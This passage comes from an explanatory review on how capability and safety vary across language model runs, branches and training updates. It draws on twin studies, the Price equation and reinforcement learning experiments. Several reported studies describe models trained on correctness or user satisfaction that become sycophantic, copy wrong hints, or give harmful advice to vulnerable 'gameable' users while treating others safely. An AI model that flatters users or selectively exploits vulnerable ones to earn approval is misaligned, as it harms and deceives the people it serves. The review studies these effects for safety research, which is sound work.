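The share of variance that twins have in common is a rough equivalent of heritability. Among models with the same recipe, the pretraining run accounts for 32 / (32 + 19), or 63%, of the variance in average refusal. The figure is 64% with the second labelling model, so the pretraining run's share seems to depend less on the labels than the recipe's share does. The comparison with genetics is loose because a chick gets half of each parent's genes, in a new combination, whereas a model trained from a checkpoint starts with all of its parent's weights.

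These results also matter for cross-model correlations, which usually include one run per recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order was opposite to that of the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. Pretraining again could therefore have reversed some of the differences in a plot of released models.

### Repeating a run and changing the safety data

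Twins might be alike simply because their base model came from one seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The runs diverged from the first step because of small differences in how graphics chips calculate. The first repeat's final weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

The average profile correlation among the repeats and the original was 0.844. For the same data recipe, it was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for twins. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. Models from the same run resemble each other because they share its finished weights, and repeating the instructions that produced those weights recovers little of the resemblance.

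The second test changed the safety data. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples, out of about 866,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning, with the same number from other public sources. With the new data, twins again correlated more than separate runs, by 0.178. But two models from the same run, one trained on each set of safety data, correlated at only 0.558, while Chang and colleagues had predicted above 0.811 before the test. Changing the safety data therefore altered the profile more than changing the pretraining run did, and they limit their claim to models with the same post-training.

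Part of this drop may come from overlap between the tests and the original training data. The correlation was 0.821 on prompts from one benchmark and 0.390 on prompts from another. The examples that Chang and colleagues had removed included training prompts from the second benchmark's developers. All twelve models trained on the new data still matched their own pretraining run better than any of the other 74, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

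Heritability also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. The 19% share for safety training comes from changing only the order of its examples. If developers also used different safety data, as they do in practice, the inherited share would probably be smaller. The models are also small by current standards. Chang and colleagues found the same gap between twins and separate runs at 150 million and 300 million weights, but tested no models above a billion.

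### Capability in the same design

The twin study measures one safety trait, and its only evidence on capability is a comparison with the base models' average on ten benchmarks. Refusal rates and benchmark scores correlated at 0.41 across the 25 recipes and at 0.34 across the 75 base models. Chang and colleagues calculated no interval for either figure, and one recipe was an outlier. These cross-model correlations don't show whether a run that is more capable than others on the same data also tends to be safer.

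Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that capability can also vary between runs. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The models' final pretraining errors were within 5% of each other. Each model then learned a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join cities. Training used cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

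The models' accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the runs fourteen times each with the data in different orders, and for most of them the order mattered much less than the pretraining run. They also improved a poor run by training its internal representation of the cities to match a good run's, but training it to imitate the good run's outputs did not help. They relate this to subliminal learning, in which a teacher's outputs pass on its traits only if the student has the same base model.

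Neither study measures capability and safety together, but the twin design could do so. Suppose a researcher makes k copies of each pretraining run by repeating the post-training, then scores every copy for capability (x) and safety (y). Each score has a part that all copies of the run share and a part specific to the copy:

x = average of x + a + e

y = average of y + b + d

Here a and b belong to the run, while e and d belong to the copy and include measurement error. The covariance of a and b is the inherited covariance, which corresponds to genetic covariance, and the covariance of e and d corresponds to environmental covariance. Researchers can estimate the inherited covariance in three steps.

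1. Within runs, multiply each copy's distances from its run's average on the two traits. Add up the products and divide by the number of runs times (k − 1). This mean cross-product estimates the covariance of e and d.
2. Between runs, multiply each run average's distances from the overall average on the two traits. Add up the products, multiply by k, and divide by the number of runs minus 1. Averaging over k copies leaves 1/k of the copies' covariance in the run averages, so this mean cross-product estimates k times the inherited covariance plus the covariance of e and d.
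3. Subtract the first result from the second and divide by k.

inherited covariance = (mean cross-product between runs − mean cross-product within runs) / k

The table gives an invented example with four runs and two copies of each. Each cell shows capability followed by safety.

| Run | First copy | Second copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53, 82 | 55, 84 | 54, 83 |
| 2 | 56, 82 | 58, 84 | 57, 83 |
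| 3 | 62, 73 | 64, 75 | 63, 74 |
| 4 | 65, 79 | 67, 81 | 66, 80 |

The overall average is (60, 80). Within runs, the products add up to 8, and dividing by 4 gives 2. Between runs, they add up to −45, which becomes −30 after multiplying by 2 and dividing by 3. The inherited covariance is (−30 − 2) / 2 = −16. The same steps with squares in place of products give inherited variances of 29 for capability and 17 for safety, so the inherited correlation is −16 / √(29 × 17), or about −0.72. The correlation over all eight models would be weaker, about −0.56, because it also includes the differences between copies, which in this example raise or lower both traits together.

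Chang and colleagues released the weights of their 150 models, so the main step left for such a study is to run a capability benchmark on all of them. The between-run calculation would have to compare each run with the average for its own data recipe, to keep differences between datasets out of the estimate. With three runs per recipe, this leaves 50 independent comparisons, so if the inherited correlation is near zero, its estimate would have a standard error of at least 0.14. Scoring the two traits on separate prompts would also help, because if a labelling model misread one run's style in every copy, the error would look inherited.

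The estimate would help a developer who pretrains several runs and keeps the most capable one. In the example, each extra point of inherited capability goes with a loss of 16/29 (about 0.55) points of safety, and a new copy of the chosen run should show that loss. The estimate describes differences between finished runs, so it does not predict the new changes that come from training one run further.

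Models that score the same on both traits can also react differently to the same training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights. Each branch received a final 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, maths or material about safety. After identical fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following.

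Identical preference tuning then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and by 24.0 in the safety-text branch. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the safety-text branch's refusal rate again fell far less. Since the two branches started with nearly equal scores, a covariance calculated from those scores could not have predicted which would lose more.

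## Correlation inside one training run

Models with nearly equal scores can lose very different amounts of safety under the same training, so a developer who wants to know how training affects safety has to look inside the run. Within a single lineage, researchers can measure a correlation by following one model's scores across checkpoints, comparing several branches trained from the same checkpoint, or comparing many answers written by one checkpoint. These three correlations can have different signs in the same run.

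### Scores over successive checkpoints

Suppose the training data mixes maths problems with examples of refusing harmful requests. Over five checkpoints, the capability score rises from 40 to 48, 54, 58 and 60, and the refusal rate rises from 60 to 70, 77, 82 and 85. The two correlate at more than 0.99. But if the maths problems teach only maths and the safety examples teach only refusal, the scores correlate only because both rose during the same training run, and removing the safety examples would flatten the refusal curve without changing the capability curve.

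Two series can also correlate strongly without a steady trend. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated random walks often have large correlations. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites later work that puts the standard deviation of Pearson's coefficient at about 0.49 for such pairs. This figure doesn't shrink towards zero as the series get longer, as it would for independent observations, because each value in a random walk includes all the earlier steps.

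Using ranks instead of raw values hardly helps. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) puts the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient at about 0.47. With 2,000 observations, any coefficient beyond ±0.044 is significant under the usual test, so almost any two unrelated walks appear related. Saving more checkpoints would make a developer more confident in the correlation without making it more informative.

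Correlations between steps are more reliable than correlations between levels. Zhu and Xie simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated walks at each of several lengths and measured their distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. It averaged about 0.50 between the walks at every length, but the average between their individual steps fell from 0.24 for series of 50 to 0.025 for series of 5,000.

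A developer can also correlate the changes in capability and safety from one checkpoint to the next. But these changes are often smaller than the measurement error, and even a real correlation would not show whether learning maths had changed the refusal rate.

### Branches from one checkpoint

Suppose the developer takes a checkpoint that refuses 80% of harmful requests and trains three copies of it on the same maths data, each with a different random seed.

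| Branch | Capability score | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 78 |
| 2 | 54 | 74 |
| 3 | 58 | 70 |
| Average | 54 | 74 |

The average branch refuses 6 points less than the original checkpoint, and keeping the most capable branch lowers refusal by another 4 points. Only the additional 4 points depend on the covariance between capability and refusal across branches. If the refusal rates had come out in the opposite order, the covariance would be positive and keeping the most capable branch would recover 4 of the 6 lost points, but the average loss would be the same. The covariance therefore predicts the effect of choosing between branches, but not the effect of training that all the branches share.

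*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. Every run made the model substantially more harmful, so a developer who chose the safest of the five would still have a less safe model than before. Scores differed most between seeds for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for four passes over the Dolly instruction dataset, with harmfulness ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

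A researcher with many branches can estimate how traits vary together. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made branches without training by adding small random numbers to all the weights of a finished model. They scored 500 branches on seven tasks in maths, coding, story writing and chemistry, and calculated the average correlation between tasks. This correlation fell steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Abilities that rise together across released models may therefore vary much more independently among branches of a single large model.

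Gan and Isola conclude that the branches are specialists that gain on some tasks and lose on others. A low average correlation doesn't by itself show this, since a correlation of zero means only that a branch's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. Noise in the scores would also push the correlations towards zero.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, question whether the branches contain different skills. Gan and Isola had greatly raised accuracy by selecting the branches that did best on a small set of examples and having them vote on answers. Dufour's group got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed set of random preferences for some tokens over others, then selected and voted as before. On competition maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter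 OLMo 3 model from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. The researchers don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but show that the gains don't require it.

Gan and Isola changed the weights at random rather than by training, and all seven of their tasks measure capability. Their method could be used to estimate how capability and safety vary among branches, but their results don't provide that estimate.

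### Answers from one checkpoint

A language model can answer the same question in many ways because it samples each token from a probability distribution. Some answers will be correct, some will flatter the user, and some will do both. Reinforcement learning acts on this variation by making high-scoring answers more likely.

Soubki and colleagues derive a formula for the effect on any trait. Each member of their population is a prompt x paired with an answer a, and a trait score s(x, a) measures how much of the trait the pair shows. The model's trait level T is the average of s, weighted by each pair's probability Pr. E stands for an average, and all averages and covariances below use the probabilities before the update.

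The update multiplies each pair's probability by a weight ω, so an answer with ω = 1.5 becomes 50% more likely. Since the new probabilities must add up to 1, the average of ω is 1. The trait score may also change, from s to s + Δs. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The new trait level is the sum of (new probability) × (new score) over all pairs.
2. Each new probability equals ω times the old one, so the new level is E[ω(s + Δs)], or E[ωs] + E[ωΔs].
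3. The old level is E[s]. Subtracting it gives ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs].
4. Because E[ω] = 1, E[s] equals E[ω]E[s], and E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] is the definition of a covariance.

The result is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published for biological populations in the early 1970s. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. The remaining term, the transmission term, captures changes in the score of the same prompt and answer.

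The transmission term is zero for a trait scored from the text alone, as long as the scorer stays the same. Replacing the judge model halfway through the run, for example, could change the scores. With a fixed scorer, an answer that praises a user's wrong sum is flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it, so Δs = 0. The transmission term matters for traits inside the model, such as how strongly an internal feature responds to a text, because training can change the response to identical text.

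In a hypothetical example, a model has four possible answers to a maths question. Training rewards only correctness. An answer gets a safety score of 1 if it does not flatter the user and 0 if it does.

| Answer | Correct | Safety score s | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| C | No | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
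| D | No | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The update lowers the safety level from 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 to 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, a fall of 0.08. The equation gives the same result. E[ωs] is 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.52, and subtracting E[ω]E[s] = 1 × 0.60 gives a covariance of −0.08. The reward does not depend on whether an answer is flattering. Safety falls because this model's correct answers happen to be flattering more often (60% of the time) than its wrong ones (20%).

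If training keeps treating all correct answers alike, this effect ends once every answer is correct. The safety level will then be 0.40, the share of plain answers among the correct ones. Further training on this question won't change it, because selection was acting on differences in correctness and none remain. Selection also uses up its variation in the computer model by Bohren and colleagues.

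*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the breeder's equation from the Price equation, whose transmission term cancels the part of the selected parents' advantage that their offspring don't inherit. Nothing cancels for traits measured on a text, because the selected text keeps its whole score. If correct answers are more flattering, selecting them therefore also selects more flattering answers, whatever the reason for the correlation.

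Some correlations among the answers still have no effect. The set of test prompts stays the same, so an answer can gain probability only if other answers to the same prompt lose it. The average of ω is therefore 1 for each prompt, and only differences between answers to the same prompt contribute to the covariance. If a model flatters users mainly on easy questions, flattery and correctness will correlate across all its answers. But if its flattering and plain answers to any given question are correct equally often, rewarding correctness in the way the table shows will not change the flattery rate.

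The equation also applies to branches. Frank gives a rearranged version that separates the average change across all members of a population from the covariance between their success and their later scores. For the three branches above, the average change is −6 and the covariance is −4. A researcher can break down the −6 further by applying the equation to the answers each branch writes.

### Testing the equation

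The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers that fit the definitions, and experiments can't test whether it is true. Frank calls it a "mathematical tautology" and cites critics who think it therefore explains nothing. He replies that an equivalent form can still be useful if it separates quantities that people would otherwise confuse. The experiments by Soubki and colleagues can show whether a practical number of sampled answers is enough to estimate the equation's terms, and how traits change when the reward doesn't depend on them.

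The study began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and every answer had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of earning a reward. Each answer either had or lacked a trait that was more or less common among high-quality answers, depending on the setting. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

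The trait was never part of the reward, and the reward rose in the same way in every setting. The trait became more common where it correlated with quality and less common where it correlated with low quality. Where no answer had the trait, its frequency could not change. Soubki and colleagues also estimated the covariance from samples. With at least 64 sampled answers per update, the estimated total change over 2,000 updates was within about 0.005 of the exact total.

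### Arithmetic with hints

In the next test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each training prompt included a guess from the user, such as "My guess is B," except in a control condition with no guesses. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The runs with guesses differed only in how often the user was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Each run consisted of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

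The sycophancy test used 512 separate questions, each with two different wrong hints. It measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named another wrong option. The difference is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

| Hints right during training | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Near zero |
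| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every wrong hint |

For every condition, they estimated the change in the trait score from sampled answers. They took answers from one checkpoint, calculated how much more or less likely the next checkpoint was to write each one, and computed the covariance between this change in likelihood and the trait score. The sum of these covariances over the run was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly from separate samples.

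The reward rule, starting model and arithmetic questions were the same in every condition, yet training produced an extremely sycophantic model in some runs and no detectable change in others. The covariance between correct answers and agreement therefore depends on the training environment as well as the model. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. One that is right 50% of the time is twice as good, so copying it would help a model that is weak at arithmetic. A model that could already solve the questions might gain less from copying, but Soubki and colleagues tested only this small model.

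Training also never rewarded a wrong answer, so the result differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward.

### Features inside the model

To measure traits inside the model, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a set, here of 32,768. They applied it partway through Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with two billion weights. Before training, they correlated each feature's activity with whether the answer was correct. They then tracked the five features with the highest correlations, the five with the most negative, and five controls with correlations near zero.

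They trained the model for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed only the layers after the point where they read the features. Each text therefore produced the same features at every checkpoint, so the transmission term was zero. Over single updates, the change estimated from the covariance had a correlation of 0.98 with the directly measured change. The slope between them was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates are the right size on average.

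The initial correlations generally predicted the direction of change. Features correlated with correct answers became more active, those correlated with wrong answers became less active, and the controls stayed close to their starting levels overall. The changes levelled off after about three to five updates, although the share of correct training answers kept rising. In the four-answer example, by contrast, the trait keeps changing as long as wrong answers remain. Since the transmission term was zero, the covariance must have fallen to about zero while the model was still learning. A correlation measured before training may therefore describe only a short part of the run.

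Soubki and colleagues then repeated the experiment but trained all the layers, so that the features could respond differently to the same text. The table shows the first three updates in one of three runs, measured with fresh samples.

| Feature | Initial correlation with correctness | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30882 | 0.26 | +0.43 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| 30964 | 0.26 | +0.16 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
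| 27505 | 0.26 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 25562 | −0.40 | −0.64 | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| 22348 | −0.37 | −0.83 | −0.02 | −0.85 |
| 10288 (control) | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The top three features had almost the same initial correlation, but selection changed one of them more than four times as much as another. Part of the difference is probably scale, because a correlation has no units and a feature whose activity varies more between answers can also change more. Soubki and colleagues also calculated the initial correlations over answers to many questions at once, so a feature that is active mainly on easy questions would have a positive correlation even if it didn't distinguish correct from wrong answers to any particular question.

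Feature 27505 shows why the transmission term matters. Answers with more of this feature became more likely, but the model also activated the feature less on the same text. The second effect was larger, so the feature's average activity fell. The signs of these changes were the same in all three runs. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that training had selected against the feature. On average, transmission was 55% as large as the total change for the five features with positive initial correlations and only 2% as large for the five with negative ones. Soubki and colleagues don't explain the difference.

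The method also becomes less reliable when checkpoints are far apart. Over the first three updates, the probabilities changed so much that a few answers dominated the calculation, and 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore checked those estimates with fresh samples.

### Reward and reinforcement

The weight ω measures how an update changes an answer's probability, not the reward the answer received. Training changes the whole model's parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others that nobody scored. Before an update, a developer can measure the correlation between a trait and the reward, but not the covariance between the trait and ω.

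Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, model an ideal form of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The average level of any behaviour then changes by its covariance with this exponential weight, divided by the weight's average. When β is small, this change is approximately β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. Weak optimisation therefore increases sycophantic agreement with a false belief if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections do.

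Strong optimisation can reverse this direction. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and each earns a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of those earn 0 while 10% earn 5, so they average 0.5, less than the corrections.

| Optimisation strength β | Average weight of a correction | Average weight of an agreeing answer | Share of agreeing answers after training |
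|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 49% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 15.74 | 85% |

Weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement, as expected from the average rewards. Strong optimisation increases it, because the few agreeing answers that earn a reward of 5 come to dominate. A developer who measured only the correlation between agreement and reward would wrongly expect agreement to fall under strong optimisation too.

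Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about average rewards with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models, which estimate how much people would like an answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

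They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but choosing among finished answers doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't test how reinforcement on one question affects answers to another.

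### Why the equation does not forecast

Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and does not forecast a training run. To calculate ω, a researcher needs the checkpoints from before and after the update, and could simply measure the trait at each. The equation also shows how much of the change came from making some answers more likely and how much from a changed response to the same text.

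Forecasting several updates is harder still, because the equation takes one step's probabilities and weights as given and does not provide the next step's. Biologists call this problem a lack of dynamic sufficiency. Frank explains that it comes from the information put into the equation, so any other method with the same information would have it too. A forecast needs an additional assumption about how the covariance will change, such as the assumption in the four-answer example that training would keep treating all correct answers alike. Soubki and colleagues suggest looking for such assumptions and testing them by experiment.

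The developer in the opening case faces another obstacle in predicting how maths training will change refusals. In the hint and feature experiments, Soubki and colleagues measured the traits on the same kinds of question that they used for training. Answers to maths problems vary in flattery, so a developer can check before training whether the flattering ones are more often correct. But maths problems don't ask for help with fraud, so the rewarded answers contain no refusals of harmful requests to correlate with correctness. The Price equation still applies on a separate set of harmful requests, where ω measures how the maths training changed the probability of each refusal. Those changes come entirely from how training on one kind of prompt affects answers to another, and the developer can find them only by training a model and testing it.

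## Experiments that train models and watch safety change

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) further trained each of 11 chat models that Ren and colleagues had compared. The models have 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and they include five from the Qwen 1.5 family, three Llamas, two Gemmas and Yi-6B. Ren and colleagues had already scored them for capability and safety, so Eshuijs and colleagues could check whether those scores predicted how a model would turn out after more training.

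### Training chatbots to please their users

The reward in this study was user satisfaction. Each model acted as a chatbot in three simulated settings.

| Environment | Situation | Harmful way to please the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot talks to someone with an ongoing problem, such as heavy drinking | Encourage the behaviour |
| Action Advice | A general chatbot advises someone who is thinking of taking up something harmful, such as smoking | Encourage the behaviour |
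| Political QA | A general chatbot answers questions about politics | Echo the user's ideology |

The users were simulated. Another language model read each conversation, along with a note about what the user wanted, and predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful answers. One, for example, wants to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it. The other half preferred sound or balanced answers.

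The chatbot never saw the note, but in Therapy Talk its prompt described the user's character, for instance as someone who acts on advice without question. In the other two environments, it had to infer the type of user from the writing style. Gameable users sounded as if they wanted approval in Action Advice, and as if they had already made up their minds in Political QA.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained every model in every environment with three random seeds, for a total of 99 runs. Each run had 300 steps of GRPO, with two prompts per step and five answers per prompt. A separate judge model scored how harmful the answers were, also from 1 to 10.

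The main measure is the harmful-exploitation gap, which is the average harm score of answers to gameable users minus the average for other users. If a model's answers average 6 for gameable users and 2 for the others, the gap is 4. Eshuijs and colleagues smoothed the gap over ten steps and recorded its highest value during the run. The gap measures selective harm, so a model that gave everyone equally bad advice would score zero.

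To check the judge, the three researchers rated 150 answers themselves. The judge's ranking agreed with theirs about as well as they agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82), although it rated the advice answers as less harmful than they did. The simulated user ratings are less reliable. When a second model predicted the same ratings, its predictions were within one point of the first model's only 12% of the time.

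### Which models became harmful

The table shows how scores before training correlated with the largest gap during training. In the first two rows, a positive number means that more capable or larger models tended to become more harmful. Higher benchmark scores mean a safer model, so a benchmark that predicts harm as expected should have a negative number.

| Score before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
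|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities score | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Number of weights | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination (DiscrimEval) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Power-seeking (MACHIAVELLI) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

More capable models did less harm in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. With 11 models, a correlation coefficient is significant at the 5% level only beyond about ±0.62, so most of the safety benchmarks did not significantly predict harm in any environment. These include two bias benchmarks and a calibration measure that the table leaves out. The discrimination benchmark correlated significantly with harm in two environments, but with opposite signs, much like model size.

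The sycophancy benchmark did predict harm in Action Advice, where models that had flattered less before training also became less harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbot in Action Advice has to infer what the user wants to hear, which is close to what the benchmark tests. Capability may instead explain the result. Ren and colleagues had found that more capable chat models flatter more. Capability correlates with the gap at +0.90 and sycophancy at −0.87, so the two scores must correlate at about −0.57 or more strongly among these models. Eleven models are too few to tell which of the two matters.

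The correlations are also less certain than their size suggests. Even if the 11 models were independent, the −0.63 in Therapy Talk would be compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to −0.05, and five of them are siblings, so they are not independent. Eshuijs and colleagues recalculated the capability correlations after leaving out one model at a time. The results stayed between −0.83 and −0.58 in Therapy Talk and between 0.78 and 0.89 in Action Advice. In Political QA they ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, all below the full result of 0.76. Such recalculated values normally fall on both sides of the full result, so the published Political QA figures are inconsistent with each other and deserve the least trust.

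### Siblings and the trend across families

In Therapy Talk, Eshuijs and colleagues averaged the reward and the harm of each model's ten highest-reward answers to gameable users. Across the families, larger models earned high rewards with much less harm. But within each family that had several models, the model with the highest reward was also the most harmful. These were the Qwen with 4 billion weights, the Llama with 8 billion and the Gemma with 2 billion. If reward and harm were unrelated, the same model would rank first on both in all three families about one time in 30.

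This resembles the invented lineages in which training lowered safety but the more capable lineages were safer. The resemblance is only partial, because siblings are separate networks and reward is not the same as capability. For example, the Qwen model with the highest reward is smaller than two of its siblings.

A single test during training can also mislead. The same Qwen model's gap did not rise during the first half of the run, but then it climbed sharply and ended above those of the two smallest Qwen models, so a test at the halfway point would have missed the increase.

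### Changing the environment to reverse the correlation

Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar tasks, but capability correlated with harm in opposite directions in the two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three cumulative steps that made it more like Therapy Talk.

1. They told the chatbot that it was a therapist. This alone removed the positive correlation between model size and harm.
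2. They added descriptions of the user's character to the chatbot's prompt, so that it no longer had to infer who was vulnerable. The correlations moved slightly further towards those in Therapy Talk, but varied a lot between runs.
3. They drew the messages of both kinds of user from the same pool, so that writing style no longer gave the gameable users away. The correlations then came close to those in Therapy Talk.

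Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, such as the role of therapist, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval. Because the steps build on each other, the experiment doesn't show what the third change would have done without the first two.

The reward may also have favoured harm less strongly in Therapy Talk. Among answers to gameable users, differences in harm explained 5% of the variance in reward there, compared with 29% in Action Advice and 65% in Political QA. In both advice settings, asking the user questions also raised the reward, so a chatbot could please people without encouraging them. But the percentages pool answers to many prompts, while the Price equation uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. The percentages also depend on which answers the models wrote,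 and the answers in Therapy Talk were safer.

### Safety training as a filter on what a model tries

Eshuijs and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 in Therapy Talk. These models had not been through safety training, and their gaps were about as large as those of the smallest chat models. Chat models with 7 billion parameters did little or no harm, so size alone does not protect a model.

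The researchers attribute this to GRPO reinforcing only answers that the model itself writes, so a harmful answer has to appear among the five samples before training can make it more common. If a model gives harmful advice 20% of the time, 67% of groups of five will contain at least one harmful answer. If it does so 1% of the time, 5% of groups will. Safety training may protect a model by making harmful answers too rare to be reinforced. But base models also lack training in following instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

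An earlier study of the same environments collected 160 answers at a time and trained on the ten best and the ten worst, so a rare harmful answer that scored well could enter the training data. This difference in method may be why results on model size differ between studies.

Behaviour before training was a weak predictor of behaviour after it. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights all started with a gap of zero but ended with very different gaps. Eshuijs and colleagues also sampled 100 answers from each model in each environment before training, and found no significant correlation between the starting gap and size, capability or sycophancy. This correlation result is indirect evidence, since it doesn't compare the starting gap with the final one.

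Another test compared the probabilities each model gave to harmful and safe answers before training. Within families, more capable models nearly always gave harmful answers a lower probability relative to safe ones. This held in all three environments, although capable models became more harmful in two of them.

The study shows which lineages get worse under one kind of training, and how this depends on the environment. It doesn't show whether the correlation between capability and safety across models matches the change within a lineage. To test that, the researchers would have had to make the models more capable and measure both traits before and after, but they rewarded user satisfaction instead and did not run capability benchmarks on the trained models. The +0.90 therefore means that more capable models became more harmful when trained to please users, not that raising a model's capability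 makes it more harmful.

### Training on maths and code

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the opening case. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths or programming, where an automatic check decides the reward. For contrast, they included two models that other groups had trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

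On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on checkable tasks can improve reasoning without weakening safety. However, the results varied widely between lineages. The table shows the share of harmless answers on the largest test set, which contains 1,000 of the prompts.

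| Parent model | Further training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths (REINFORCE++) | 37.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths (GRPO) | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 85.7 | 82.9 |
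| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 90.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 90.1 | 49.7 |

The average improvement under reinforcement learning comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most prompts before training. In the other four comparisons, the model became less safe, by 2.8 points on average. The largest fall, 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, is nearly four times its standard error, although that model barely changed on the four smaller test sets. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, the best forecast from these data is that reinforcement learning will make it slightly less safe.

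The three branches of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were all trained to reason better, but they lost 6, 18 and 40 points, so the training method can matter a lot. Their training data also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. No single within-lineage correlation would predict the outcome for every method of raising a parent model's capability.

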